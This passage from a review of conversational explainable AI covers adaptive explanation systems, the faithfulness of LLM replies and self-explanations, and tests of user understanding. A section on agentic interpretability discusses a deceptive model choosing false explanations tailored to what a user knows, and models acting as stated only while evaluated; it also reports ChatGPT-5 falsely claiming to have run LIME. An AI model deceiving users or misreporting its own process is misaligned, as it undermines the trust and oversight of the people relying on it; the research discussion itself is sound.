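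The program counts a block as finished when every fact in it has passed 0.75. It earns a reward of 100 for finishing, and until then it loses one point per step for every fact that hasn't passed. The best policy therefore finishes the block quickly, so the program has to plan ahead. If the fact in the table is the last one left, a repetition is the most likely move to succeed, but it leaves the level at 0.74. It would have to succeed twice, which takes 7.4 attempts on average. A detail has to succeed only once, which takes 5.6 attempts, and an example takes 8.3. Adding a detail is the best choice, although it is neither the most likely to succeed nor the most instructive.

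When a block contains several facts, there are too many possible sequences to compare them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations at random, runs more simulations of those that have gone well so far, and then makes the most promising first move.

If the listener reacts to a fact with a plus, the program sets the fact's level to 0.9. A minus resets the level to its starting value, and if she doesn't react, the program relies on its forecast. At the end of each block, the program also updates its estimates of her attentiveness and expertise. The new attentiveness is the average of the old value and the share of utterances she reacted to, so a listener who started at 0.3 and reacted to eight out of ten would now be at 0.55. Positive reactions to difficult facts raise the expertise estimate, and negative reactions to easy ones lower it. The program then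 uses the new estimates to plan the next block.

The program treats a click on the plus as near proof that the listener has understood. The level of understanding isn't strictly a probability, but the program uses it to decide when to move on. A listener who clicks the plus out of politeness therefore takes any fact past the threshold at once. A fact can also pass the threshold more slowly when the listener gives no feedback, because the forecasts assume some progress. Robrecht and Kopp provided for blocks that check understanding, but left them out of their first tests.

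Those tests used simulated listeners. The program started with one of three partner models, named after characters in the Harry Potter books. Hermione was attentive and expert, Ron was expert but inattentive, and Harry was neither. The simulated reactions followed one of three fixed patterns, which did not always match the character. Within the first three or four blocks, the program had largely corrected a mismatched model, and its estimate of expertise ended at about the same value wherever it had started. The program needed four utterances to explain the board to Hermione and eight for Harry, whom it also told that the board was wooden and that it goes on a table. Because the listeners' reactions came from fixed probabilities and not from any understanding, the tests show only that the partner model follows reactions.

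### What adaptation gained and cost

*A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023) then tested adaptive explanations with people, again using a game as the subject. One group couldn't respond to the explanation, another could respond but the explanation didn't adapt, and a third got an interactive explanation that adapted. According to a later related paper, *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), both interactive versions improved general understanding, but only the adaptive one significantly improved deep understanding. The 2023 study concluded that whether a system should adapt depends on the goal of the explanation, the complexity of the subject and outside constraints. Time is one such constraint. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) reports from earlier research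 that interactive explanations can improve tested understanding but may lower efficiency and satisfaction because they take longer. It also reports that adaptive explanations have not consistently done better than non-adaptive ones.

*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) extended the partner model to track four features of the user in addition to her understanding of each fact: expertise, cognitive load (how much of her working memory the task takes up), attentiveness and cooperativeness. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, updates all four together after every turn. For expertise, the researchers relied on their earlier studies, in which people who rated themselves as more expert gave more positive feedback. Negative feedback showed no such relation. The version they later tested with people infers cognitive load from whether someone types more slowly and deletes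 more than usual. In general, the program uses its estimates of what the user knows to choose what to explain next, and the four features to choose how to explain it. For example, someone with high expertise is more likely to be told that Quarto differs from chess because the opponent chooses your piece, while a novice gets the plain rule.

The 2026 paper reports a test of this program with 199 people. The baseline version stated each fact once and accepted no feedback. A second version updated only its estimate of what the user knew, and the full version updated everything. Users could click a smiling or frowning face or type a question. Afterwards they took a 32-item test on the rules and on what to do in a given position.

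Users of the full version scored significantly higher than the baseline group on both general and deep understanding. Users of the second version did not differ significantly from either group. The paper concludes that tracking the four features fosters understanding. That doesn't follow, because showing that the extra features help would require a significant difference between the full and second versions.

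Another weakness of the comparison with the baseline is that both adaptive versions took nearly twice as many turns, 146 and 147 on average against 80. People who hear more about a game may understand it better even without adaptation. A fairer baseline would add the same number of repetitions and examples but choose them without regard to the user's reactions. The 2023 study came closer to this because its middle group could also interact with the program.

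Each turn stayed on the screen for five to eight seconds, so the baseline took 7 to 11 minutes and the full version about 12 to 20, not counting typing time. Users reported being neither more nor less satisfied with the longer explanation. They felt more in control, but found the full version less consistent, less structured and less relevant than the baseline. One likely cause is that the program sometimes interpreted a question correctly but explained something else first, because it estimated that the user lacked the background knowledge for the answer. A good teacher might do this too, but would tell the student they were doing it. The researchers want the program to be able to explain these changes of order and to ask users directly whether they have understood, which it cannot yet do.

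Such a program would be harder to build for the bank. The rules of Quarto are the same for everyone, and the researchers could take the blocks and the difficulty of each fact from recordings of people explaining the game. A bank has no such recordings for its scoring model. The points that matter also differ between applicants, since one may need to understand an interaction that hardly affects another. Some points emerge only when the system runs the model in response to a question. Research on human explainers offers little to copy from, because according to Buhl, Fisher and Rohlfing, little is known about whether and how people revise their picture of a listener during an explanation.

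### A language model with instructions to co-construct

Developers could simply tell a general-purpose language model to monitor and scaffold, with no need for a list of facts or constants set by hand. Fichtel and colleagues tried this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In one condition, they instructed the model only to act as an explainer. In the other, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to do both without drawing attention to it. Participants had 15 minutes to learn as much as they could about Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle. The researchers kept the data of 277 people after excluding those who had not asked about their topic.

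| | Plain instructions | Co-constructive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from each participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Sentences in each reply from the model | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Self-rated understanding before, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated understanding after, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Correct on 14 agree-or-disagree statements (%) | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| Correct on five questions about applying the topic (%) | 67.0 | 69.5 |
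| How co-constructive the model seemed, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The longer instructions led the model to give shorter replies, ask more questions to check understanding, and test prior knowledge more often. Participants also wrote more and explained things themselves more often. But they did no better on the tests, where neither difference between the groups was significant.

Both groups felt they understood much more after the conversation. How much they actually learned is unknown, because Fichtel and colleagues tested them only afterwards, to keep them from learning from the questions. Guessing on every agree-or-disagree statement would give a score of about 50%, so a score of 75% is less impressive than it looks.

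The researchers found the model's scaffolding inconsistent. They used an index of text difficulty to check whether its explanations became easier to read after a participant signalled that they hadn't understood. Difficulty fell by about 10% for sleep and 9% for black holes, but more than doubled for Quarto. There were only 14 such moments, two of them about Quarto, so these figures alone are weak evidence. A close reading of nine conversations is more informative. The model often asked whether the participant would like to know more about some subtopic, which leaves the participant to work out what they are missing. With the plain instructions it tended to lecture, and one participant wrote, "Yeah, this is a lot can we take it bit by bit".

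Fichtel and colleagues expected co-constructive behaviour to improve understanding, as earlier studies had found, so they blame the model's poor scaffolding for the result. They may be right, but the scores would have been the same if check questions don't help much in a 15-minute conversation. Participants who explained more themselves scored slightly higher, though they may have been keener or better informed from the start.

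Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the researchers tried only one set of detailed instructions, which they thought could be improved. Language models have become far more capable since then, so the result is poor evidence of how well a current one would do. The 2026 paper on SNAPE-PM lists a comparison with an agent run entirely by a language model as future work.

When a reply didn't help, Fichtel and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misjudged what the participant understood or had judged it correctly and then explained badly. This difficulty may persist with better models. SNAPE-PM's developers can tell which happened by checking the system's estimate of the user's understanding. They use a language model only to interpret the questions that users type. A bank could extend this arrangement by letting a language model interpret the applicant's replies and word the explanations,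 while ordinary software keeps the estimates.

### When the estimate is wrong

If the system overestimates what the applicant understands, it stops explaining too early, and if it underestimates her, it wastes her time on things she already knows. An underestimate can be hard to correct, because she has few chances to show that she could follow more when the system gives her only the simplest statements. The system may also misread her behavior. Both versions of SNAPE lower their estimate of attentiveness when a user rarely reacts, so they treat someone who listens closely but clicks nothing as distracted.

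Stereotypes can get into the system through its starting estimate of what a user understands. Suppose the bank's system sets this estimate by schooling, at 0.7 for applicants with a degree and 0.2 for those without. Two applicants, one with a degree and one without, both understand the overlap between debt and income, and each answers the three-option question correctly. The graduate's estimate rises to 0.88 and the system moves on. The other applicant's rises only to 0.43, and she has to answer two more such questions correctly to reach 0.87. She faces these extra questions even if the starting estimates are accurate on average for each group.

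In the SNAPE simulations, the effect of a wrong starting estimate faded after three or four blocks, but a conversation about a refused loan may end after three or four replies. It would be safer to give everyone the same starting estimate and ask one good check question early. Every applicant would have to answer an extra question, including those for whom the system would have guessed right, but the system would then rely on the applicant's own answer instead of an assumption about their group.

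The user could also correct the system if she could see its estimates. Work on tutoring software offers some support for this. In *Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Putnam, Riegel and Conati (2019) added explanations of the hints to a program that adapts its hints to students' behaviour. In the thesis *Examining the Role of Automation Transparency in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, participants learned to assemble eight shapes, and some had to restudy parts according to their mistakes. The results suggest that this adaptation may help most when learners also find out why they are restudying. Neither work concerns explanations of an AI decision, but an applicant who gets a simpler explanation than before might also want to know why.

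The theory of conversation gives another reason to show users the system's estimate of what they understand. Fisher (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations*, distinguishes common ground from knowledge that two people merely share, because common ground also requires both to be aware that they share it. A hidden estimate can't create common ground, because the applicant doesn't know what the system assumes she has understood. If the system said "I'm assuming you know that these two gains overlap", she would know and could object.

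The system should weigh her correction according to what she is correcting. If it has assumed that she has never read a chart or that she wants to appeal, it should accept her correction, because she knows better. If it has recorded that she may not have understood the overlap and she replies that she has, her reply is not much better evidence than an "okay". The system can offer her a check question, but she should be free to decline it and move on, since she bears the consequences if she is wrong.

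The bank could also misuse the estimates. It could use a record of what each applicant failed to understand to identify those who are unlikely to notice a weak justification or challenge a refusal. An applicant who suspected this would have good reason to hide her confusion, which would keep the system from helping her with it. To prevent this, the bank would have to keep the estimates away from the people and programs that decide on loans, and delete them when the conversation ends unless the applicant asks to keep them.

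## Whether a conversational explanation is true to the model

A system could estimate perfectly what the applicant understands and still tell her something false about the bank's model. To explain a decision, software first computes something from that model, such as an attribution. The dialogue model or a template then turns the result into a sentence, and the applicant forms a belief about the bank's model from what she reads.

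An error can enter through the attribution, the dialogue model's reply or the user's reading of it. If the applicant asks what counted most against her, a poor attribution method might wrongly rank her credit history first, and a reply that reported this faithfully would also be wrong. SHAP might correctly give income and debt −0.175 each, but the dialogue model might write that debt alone counted most. Even if the reply is accurate, she might misread it by adding the 0.175 for debt back to her score and expecting 0.475.

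Faithfulness has two meanings here that are easily confused. A computed explanation is faithful if it matches how the explained model behaves, while a reply is faithful if it reports the computed result without altering it or adding claims the result doesn't support. Nguyen and colleagues call the second property response-to-tool faithfulness and point out that a reply can have it even when the tool's output is incomplete or misleading. Neither property guarantees that the user will form a true belief about the model. Researchers test users' beliefs by asking them to predict what the model will do.

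The usual test of an attribution is to delete the features it ranks highest and check how the model's output changes, which works for forms as well as pictures. In the loan example, deleting a feature could mean giving it the baseline customer's value. An attribution that ranks debt first would pass, because resetting her debt turns the refusal into an approval. Resetting her credit history would still leave her score at only 0.35, so an attribution that ranks it first would fail. With many cases, researchers delete a growing share of the top-ranked features, plot how well the model still performs and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that performance collapsed after few deletions, which is expected if the model relies on the top-ranked features. But performance may also collapse because the altered inputs, such as pictures with holes in them, are unlike those the model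 was trained on.

A counterfactual is easier to test. Researchers can make the change it proposes, run the model again and check whether the decision flips. They call the share of counterfactuals that pass this test "validity".

### Checking the reply against the result

One can check a reply by splitting it into claims and looking for each claim in the tool's output. Suppose the tool returns a score of 0.55 for a debt of 5,000 with the other entries unchanged, and the dialogue model writes, "With a debt of 5,000 you would score 0.55 and get the loan, because the bank trusts careful borrowers." The output supports the score and the approval, but not the remark about careful borrowers. One also has to check whether the reply leaves out anything relevant in the output. The reply "You would get the loan" contains no false claim, but it omits the condition that nothing else changes.

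Nguyen and colleagues made a simpler comparison for SimXAI, whose language model reads the function's result before writing the reply. They used 71 questions based on artificial conversations about two models, one for the sentiment of texts and one for heart rates. For each question, they wrote the correct function output by hand and judged, with a single yes or no, whether it fully supported the system's reply. It did for 93.6% of the replies about sentiment and 91.5% of those about heart rates. These rates are high for single replies, but if errors were independent, 28% to 36% of conversations with five such replies would contain at least one that the correct output did not fully support. A larger language model might do better, but the researchers did not try any others.

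They also asked a language model to judge the replies, since checking by hand is slow. It agreed with the human judgments about 90% of the time, which they consider promising. But approving every reply would have matched the human judgments more than 91% of the time. To show that the automatic judge works, they would have to report how many of the few unfaithful replies it caught.

Leaving the check to the user doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues criticise ECHO, a similar system from 2025. Its designers accept that an answer may be wrong and rely on the user to ask the language model to try again until she is satisfied. But a user who needs an explanation doesn't know how the model being explained works, so any plausible answer is likely to satisfy her.

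### Keeping the results from the language model

Barbu and colleagues rule out misreporting by never showing the results to the language model. The language model only requests functions and writes a short text about what it is going to do, while fixed templates display the results. This arrangement, which they call "Zero-Leakage", also keeps patient data from the company that runs the language model.

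The drawback of Zero-Leakage is that the language model can't interpret a result for the person who asked. Suppose the loan applicant writes that paying off her debt is pointless because she would only get to 0.475. The language model could still reply that nobody can work out a new score by adding a bar back, since this is true of such charts in general. It could then request a run with a debt of 5,000, and the template would show 0.55 and an approval. But it couldn't explain how her own calculation went wrong, because that depends on the interaction between her debt and her income, which appears only in the results. A system that keeps a partner model and chooses the next explanation to fit it would have to choose without access to the content of its last explanation.

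A participant with physiotherapy training in the user study by Barbu and colleagues described a mild form of this problem, remarking that the assistant tended to return ranked tables when asked for the single most important factor. This is one person's complaint in a study that only five people completed properly, but any system that shows a fixed table regardless of the question gives users reason to make the same complaint.

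The guarantee against invention covers only the results of functions. If the language model calls no function, the user gets only text the model wrote itself. Barbu and colleagues collected 97 messages for which no call was appropriate and had another language model grade the replies from 0 to 1. The best of six language models averaged 0.94, and the others averaged between 0.73 and 0.80. Some models also responded to questions about treatment or prognosis by calling functions that explain the patient's prediction. The templates then display accurate results that don't answer the question.

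A user can get accurate results and still be wrong about which model produced them. When Barbu and colleagues asked five participants to describe the predictive model, one named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat. The predictions came from a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake will judge the prediction by what they know about chatbots, and the templates contain nothing that would correct them.

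Faithfulness and adaptation conflict here, but a bank could compromise between them. It could avoid the privacy problem by running the language model on its own computers. It could then give the language model the result and have it write an interpretation, while a template displays the result itself next to it. Software could also reject any sentence containing a number that isn't in the result. This would catch a wrong score but not an invented reason, such as the bank's trust in careful borrowers, so the applicant would need to know which part is calculated and which part is commentary. Some risk of a misleading comment seems worth accepting for an applicant who can't use the bare result, since she could draw the wrong conclusion even from a perfectly faithful table.

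### When the model explains itself

In the systems described so far, separate software computes the explanation, so one can compare the reply with that software's output. This comparison is impossible when a chatbot explains its own answer, because its reply is the only explanation. Such an explanation can be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful to the model. For example, a language model that refuses a loan can write that the applicant's debts were too high, whether or not they influenced the refusal, because that reason is common in explanations of refusals.

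A language model can give a false explanation of its own behavior without intending to deceive, because it has little access to the reasons for its successes and failures. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) compares this to how native speakers form correct sentences easily but struggle to state the rules they follow.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations with post-hoc methods on the same predictions. The task was to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether entries for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 refer to one camera. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the small Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model had to give its answer, an importance score for each part of the records, and a changed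 pair of records that would reverse the answer. The researchers then applied the deletion and validity tests.

| Test | Self-explanations | Post-hoc and hybrid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion test, whole entries such as the model name (area, lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Deletion test, single words (area, lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that reversed the answer, whole entries (%) | 63 to 81 | 82 to 100 |

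A user who made the changes the self-explanations suggested would therefore often have got the same answer as before. However, the post-hoc methods had the advantage of running the model many times before giving an explanation. One of them, CERTA, copies entries from other records until the answer flips, so its counterfactuals had already been tried on the model, and all of them passed the validity test. The language models had to guess which changes would reverse their answers without trying any. The difference in validity reflects the benefit of running the model more than how well either approach represents it.

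The self-explanations also varied with the prompt. Teofili and colleagues asked for them in three ways: directly, with instructions to reason step by step, and with ten worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the importance rankings from different prompts often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means the same order. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a different prompt can change how a language model reaches its answer. ChatGPT-5 was also inconsistent within single replies, which is harder to justify. Only about a third of the entries it changed in its counterfactuals were among those it had scored as most important.

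The researchers then asked each language model 20 times how it had calculated its scores. Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 mostly replied that it had run LIME and gave the formula for weighting variants by distance, but some of its replies described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama named a different method from one reply to the next. None of the models had run any of these methods. The formula would probably convince many users, perhaps most easily those with some training in machine learning.

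Teofili and colleagues still found a use for self-explanations. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, collects the features that the language model most often ranks highly under the different prompts. A post-hoc method then tests mainly those features. The results were nearly as good as those of the full post-hoc methods and took as little as a tenth of the computation. A dialogue system could likewise use the model's own account to choose which features to test, then run the model to check them before telling the user anything.

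### Whether self-explanations help predict behaviour

Most self-explanations are prose without scores, so researchers can't apply a deletion test to them directly. One common alternative is to add a cue to the question, such as a hint that a certain answer is right, and check whether the explanation mentions the cue when it has changed the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method is becoming less useful because such cues change the answers of capable models less and less often. When a cue has no effect on the answer, the test can't detect an unfaithful explanation.

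They propose to measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a language model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second language model, the predictor, sees a slightly different patient and has to guess what the first will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is

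$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the share of correct guesses. If explanations raise it from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of the 20 points that were still possible, or 30%.

A simpler test is to change one feature that the explanation mentions and check whether the answer changes. But a faithful explanation can fail this test. If the applicant's debt and her missed payments would each have been enough for a refusal, lowering the debt won't reverse it, even though the debt was a real reason. Mayne and colleagues take the related cases from existing datasets and let up to two features differ, so that the changes are realistic and the explanation has to convey how features work together.

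The evaluation covered 18 language models and used 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from medicine and business, plus moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Every model's self-explanations improved predictions, with gains between 11% and 36.5% on the measure. In the best cases, the explanations eliminated about a third of the wrong predictions.

This is good evidence that the explanations carry information, but that information may not come from the model's knowledge of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models. About nine tenths of the benefit could therefore come from a different model with access only to the question and the answer. The researchers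 rightly stress that the small remainder appeared in all five model families, which suggests some real self-knowledge. Users who hear a chatbot explain itself probably assume it has much more self-knowledge than these results suggest.

The average gain also includes explanations that misled every predictor, which made up about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although the reasonable-sounding principle implied that it would go straight again. Gains were smallest on these dilemmas, at 6% on average, compared with 43% for predictions of diabetes.

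The predictors were all language models, and people may gain less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases, a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

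In the same experiment, language models acting as predictors gained between 15 and 32 percentage points on average. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Studies that use language models as predictors can therefore show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that a person will find and use it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had warned that people may predict a model's answers from their general knowledge instead of the explanation. The round without explanations partly controls for this, since people can use their general knowledge there too.

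*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also compares self-explanations with attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and another model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched exactly.

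| Explanation of the earlier answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Template quoting the sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's explanation after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The top attribution reworded by another language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Template naming the word with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

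Reasoning written before the answer can influence that answer, which may be one reason it helped far more than an explanation written afterwards. But much of the benefit again has little to do with self-knowledge, because Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers.

The rewording result matters for any system that puts attributions into conversation. Hong and Roth told the rewording model to add nothing, but the fluent version still lost most of the benefit of the plain template. They conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. A short paraphrase presumably drops details that the quoted sentence keeps. A reply can therefore be much less useful than the attribution it reports even when it contains no false claim, which is another reason to display the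 two side by side.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports the clearest negative finding, in a study of how models explain mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. Five language models of different strengths tried to predict how two others would respond to changed prompts. The two models' ordinary self-explanations did not help the predictors. Explanations produced after training meant to improve them helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

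This doesn't contradict the positive results, because Mayne and colleagues asked about ordinary yes-or-no decisions on cases with a handful of features, where a plausible reason will often be roughly right. It is harder to guess why a model did something odd, but Tim Miller notes in his review of the social sciences that people mostly ask for explanations when something has surprised them. A self-explanation may be a useful first guess for a routine loan decision, but it deserves much less trust when a user asks a chatbot why it behaved strangely.

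Better training may still help. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its explanation lets an outside observer predict what it will do. In the paper's example, the explanation is that the model refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor rule, but an auditor who had an accurate statement of it could see exactly where the model refuses too much or too little. Such a statement can be true of the model's behaviour without describing the computation that produces it. That is enough for the loan applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model will decide.

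### A model that teaches the user about itself

Kim and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose agentic interpretability, which would make much more use of a model's ability to explain itself. Interpretability is research on how AI models work internally, and most of it inspects a model from outside, for example by tracing which internal connections produce a certain output. In agentic interpretability, the model helps by talking with the user over many turns. It keeps a mental model of what she knows and where she is confused, and uses it to offer explanations she hasn't asked for. She should in turn form a better mental model of the system.

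This is close to co-construction, except that the model being explained does the teaching and is also what the lesson is about. Kim and colleagues hope that people could learn concepts this way that no human yet has. They imagine a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then teaches her a new strategic concept step by step with puzzles chosen for her. To test what she has learned, researchers would ask her whether the concept applies in new positions and compare her answers with the program's. The paper proposes this as a research direction and reports no experiment.

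A conversational explanation may leave out an important behaviour, because its content depends on what the user asks and on the model's estimate of what she needs. Kim and colleagues accept this incompleteness, and recommend inspecting the model directly when the stakes are high, for example to find out whether it has hidden goals.

A conversation is also hard to repeat and to share. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the user's questions become part of the procedure, so the interpretation depends on the path the conversation takes. Two people may get different accounts of the same model and have no common chart to discuss. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end. That would give people something to discuss, but the model would probably repeat in the summary any mistake it made in the conversation. Recording the cases on which the model was actually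 run would be more useful, because others could run them again.

The most serious objection is that a deceptive model could mislead the user it is teaching. It could use its record of what the user knows and doesn't know to choose false explanations the user would believe. Kim and colleagues reply that the method needs a cooperative model, and that researchers should use it while most models still cooperate. They wrote in 2025 that advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception. This explains why the method may be useful for now, but it doesn't give researchers a way to tell when a particular model has stopped cooperating.

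They also suggest a way to catch a deceptive model, called "open-model surgery" after operations in which surgeons talk to a patient while probing the brain. Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of the model during the conversation and ask it to explain what changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with effects the researchers could observe for themselves, and long questioning would make this harder.

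The idea is sensible, but inconsistency is weak evidence of deception, because models that simply lack information about their own workings also give inconsistent explanations. In the experiment by Teofili and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 gave conflicting accounts of how it had calculated its scores, but there was no sign that it was hiding anything. To recognise a false explanation of what happens when a part is switched off, the researchers would also have to know what effect to expect. By then, inspecting the model would have given them much of the information they wanted.

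A user can test a model's explanations by using them to predict how it will act in new cases. If the predictions are often wrong, the explanations are bad, whether the model was deceptive or only mistaken. But a model that recognised the test could behave as it had said it would and act differently later. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models had recognised they were being evaluated. They leave open whether explanations that are faithful when a model has no reason to mislead stay faithful when it has one.

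## Whether users understand the model better after a dialogue

The applicant's chart accurately represented the bank's model, but after reading it, she expected a score of 0.475. To find out whether people understand a model better after a conversation than after seeing a chart, researchers have to test their understanding. They have used five kinds of measure, but people can do well on each without understanding the model.

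| Measure | In the loan example | How someone could do well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | predict whether the bank would approve a neighbour | by common sense about who gets loans |
| Questions about the model | name the feature that lowered her score most | by looking up the answer during the test |
| Finding the model's errors | notice that it underrates people with two jobs | by knowing a lot about borrowers |
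| Choosing the better model | pick the more accurate of two scoring programs from their charts | by learning what a good chart usually looks like |
| Self-report | rate her understanding from 1 to 7 | by feeling more confident |

These measures also capture different kinds of understanding. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues adopt Buschmeier and colleagues' distinction between comprehension, knowing how a system works, and enabledness, being able to act on what one knows. Either can be shallow or deep. An applicant who knows only that the bank would approve her with a debt of 8,000 euros can act on that without knowing why 10,000 would be too much. Another may understand that debt counts for more when income is low, but not know how much to repay. Forward simulation mostly tests enabledness. Questions about the model come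 closer to testing comprehension, provided the user can't answer them just by looking up a fact.

Even with a good measure of understanding, researchers can mistake the effects of extra content or extra time for an effect of conversation. The chat may contain more information than the chart, and people may spend longer on it. If they can still use the chat during the test, their answers show how well it retrieves facts, and they may remember none of those facts the next day. Researchers can avoid these problems by giving both groups the same content and the same time, and by taking the explanations away before the test.

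A test before the dialogue is also useful, because people already have ideas about who earns a lot or who gets a loan. Mindlin and colleagues criticise a 2019 study of an interactive interface for not including one. Its participants showed good understanding, but some of that may have come from intuitions they already had.

### An expert behind the chat window

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, wanted to know whether free-form conversation helps before anyone built a chatbot for it. They therefore had machine learning experts play the chatbot, while participants believed they were talking to a program. The 120 participants, most of them from subjects other than engineering, first saw explanations of how a neural network had classified photographs. Some came from LIME and others from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that lays a heatmap over the picture. Half the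 participants then discussed one example with the expert. The other half reread the material for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations.

Before and after the dialogue, all participants had to choose which of three networks would be most accurate on new photographs. The networks gave the same label to each of five photographs, but the explanations showed that they relied on different parts of the picture. For a Siamese cat, the right choice was the network that used both the head and the body. One of the other networks also relied on the background. A participant who guessed would be right a third of the time.

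The follow-up, *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the expert with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also process images. One group of 20 talked to the ordinary version. Another 20 talked to EMCEE, a version the researchers had trained on conversations it generated itself, after filtering out statements that seemed false. A third group of 20 reread the material. The experiment used the same choice between networks and added explanations from SHAP and integrated gradients.

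| What participants did | Explanations | Right choices before (%) | Right choices after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talked to an expert (2023) | LIME | 38 | 53 |
| reread the material (2023) | LIME | 37 | 40 |
| talked to an expert (2023) | Grad-CAM | 82 | 92 |
| reread the material (2023) | Grad-CAM | 81 | 79 |
| talked to EMCEE (2025) | average of four methods | 46 | 67 |
| talked to LLaVA-1.5 (2025) | average of four methods | 46 | 54 |
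| reread the material (2025) | average of four methods | 45 | 47 |

In both experiments, the gains differed significantly between the groups. The EMCEE group gained about one more right choice out of five. Results for single methods in the second experiment are much less reliable, because only five people in each group saw each method. Still, participants who saw integrated gradients initially chose the right network only about 21% of the time across the three groups. This is worse than guessing, so the pictures presumably led them to choose the wrong one.

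In both experiments, the researchers gave both groups the same amount of time but not the same information. Participants in the dialogue group asked the experts what a deep learning model is, what the colours in a heatmap mean and how LIME arrives at its patches. Most of the 397 questions Zhang and colleagues collected were about basic concepts or how the explanation methods work. The reading group did not get these answers. They spent 15 minutes looking again at material they had already found confusing, and then rated the explanations as less useful than before. A page answering the 20 most common questions might have helped them as much as the expert did, and would have been a fairer comparison.

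To choose well, a participant needs the rule of thumb that a good network relies on several distinctive parts of the animal and ignores the background. Zhang and colleagues selected photographs for which this rule gives the right answer, and they acknowledge that explanations are not always faithful or useful for such a choice. The test therefore shows that conversation helped people read explanations as an expert would, but not that they could predict what any of the networks would do. Someone who applied the same rule to a saliency map that merely traces outlines would trust the map even though it contains no information about the network.

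People could also apply the rule without feeling that they understood much. Those who saw heatmaps chose correctly about four times out of five before any conversation, yet rated their understanding at just over 4 on a 1-to-7 scale. After talking to the expert, they rated it at 5.4. Their sense of understanding changed more than their accuracy, which had little room to improve.

Both versions of the language model held conversations with users, but ordinary LLaVA-1.5 improved users' choices by 8 percentage points and EMCEE by 21. Annotators judged about 72% of LLaVA-1.5's sampled replies and 83% of EMCEE's to be factually correct. With 20 people in each group this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people benefit more from good answers than from the chance to ask questions. Even EMCEE was wrong in about one reply out of six. The test would not have detected it if a participant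 picked the right network every time but came away with a false belief about how SHAP works.

### The same answers in a menu and in a report

Mindlin and colleagues gave both of their groups the same content. The model being explained predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year from features such as age, occupation and investment gains. The researchers had first tried a diabetes model on 80 students. Some of them searched the internet for the medical terms or guessed, and they struggled to remember numerical thresholds from one case to the next. Everyone knew something about income, and most of the income model's features were categories.

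The experiment had three phases. Participants first predicted the model's output for several people without help, which measured their intuition. In the learning phase, they made a prediction, saw the model's own prediction and received explanations, then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the same person. In the last phase, they predicted the output for the people from the first phase again, without explanations. The researchers adjusted the scores because some cases were harder than others.

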